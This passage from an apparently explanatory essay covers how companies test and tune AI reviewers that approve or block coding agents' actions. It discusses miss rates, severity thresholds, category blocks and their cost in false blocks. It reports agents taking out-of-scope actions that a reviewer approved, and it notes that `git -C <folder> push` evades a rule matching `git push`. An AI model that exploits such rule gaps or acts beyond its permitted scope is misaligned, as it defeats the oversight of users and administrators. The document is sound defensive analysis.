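Every stage also needs a rule for misses. Harmful actions are too rare in ordinary work to measure the miss rate, so the company has to stage some. If the reviewer blocks all 60 actions in a test of 60 independent ones, its miss rate on actions like those is probably below 5%. A severe miss in live use should pause the rollout, whatever the average miss rate is.

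New versions should go through the same stages, because a fix can introduce new errors. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

### Harm that is rare and severe

Users notice false blocks every week, while a disastrous false approval may not happen for years. A company that responds to complaints could therefore loosen its reviewer until the reviewer fails in the few cases that matter most. Anthropic's reasoning stage somewhat supports this worry, since it reduced false blocks but increased false approvals.

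Using different thresholds for different harms helps. If a false block wastes one minute and a wrongly approved action could destroy 1,000 hours of work, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above one in 60,000. A threshold chosen for scratch files would be much too lenient for a production database.

Codex's reviewer already takes severity into account. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests that stated the permitted scope, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. This limits its leniency to less serious cases, provided its risk ratings are correct.

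A company can go further and block some categories regardless of the user's request. Anthropic already does this with data leaks, and administrators can add categories of their own. If the reviewer previously blocked a share *f*₀ of the good actions in a category, and the category contains a share *g* of all good actions, always blocking it raises the false positive rate by:

*g* × (1 − *f*₀)

Suppose 10 of the 9,980 good actions in the earlier example fall into the category, and the reviewer used to approve them all. Blocking the category raises false blocks from 40 to 50 and the rate from 0.4% to 0.5%. If 100 good actions fall into it, the rate rises to 1.4%.

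If five of the 20 harmful actions also belong to the category and the reviewer used to miss 17% of them, the rule stops about 0.85 more harmful actions. The narrow version adds about 12 false blocks for each additional harmful action stopped, compared with about 390 if the company used the fast filter alone. A narrow rule therefore prevents severe harm with far fewer false blocks than making the whole reviewer stricter.

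Each of those 12 false blocks is more disruptive than an ordinary one, though, because the agent has no acceptable route to the same result and the user always has to step in. If a category is too broad, people may switch off all the checks.

The rule also works only if the software recognizes the action. In Claude Code, a rule that matches commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <folder> push`, which also pushes. Rules that a classifier interprets are more flexible, but the classifier can misread a command.

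The ten extra blocks in the narrow version are all correct under company policy, so the false positive rate stays at 0.4% instead of rising to 0.5%. The company should report such blocks separately, so that pressure to lower the overall rate doesn't lead someone to weaken the rules against the worst harms.
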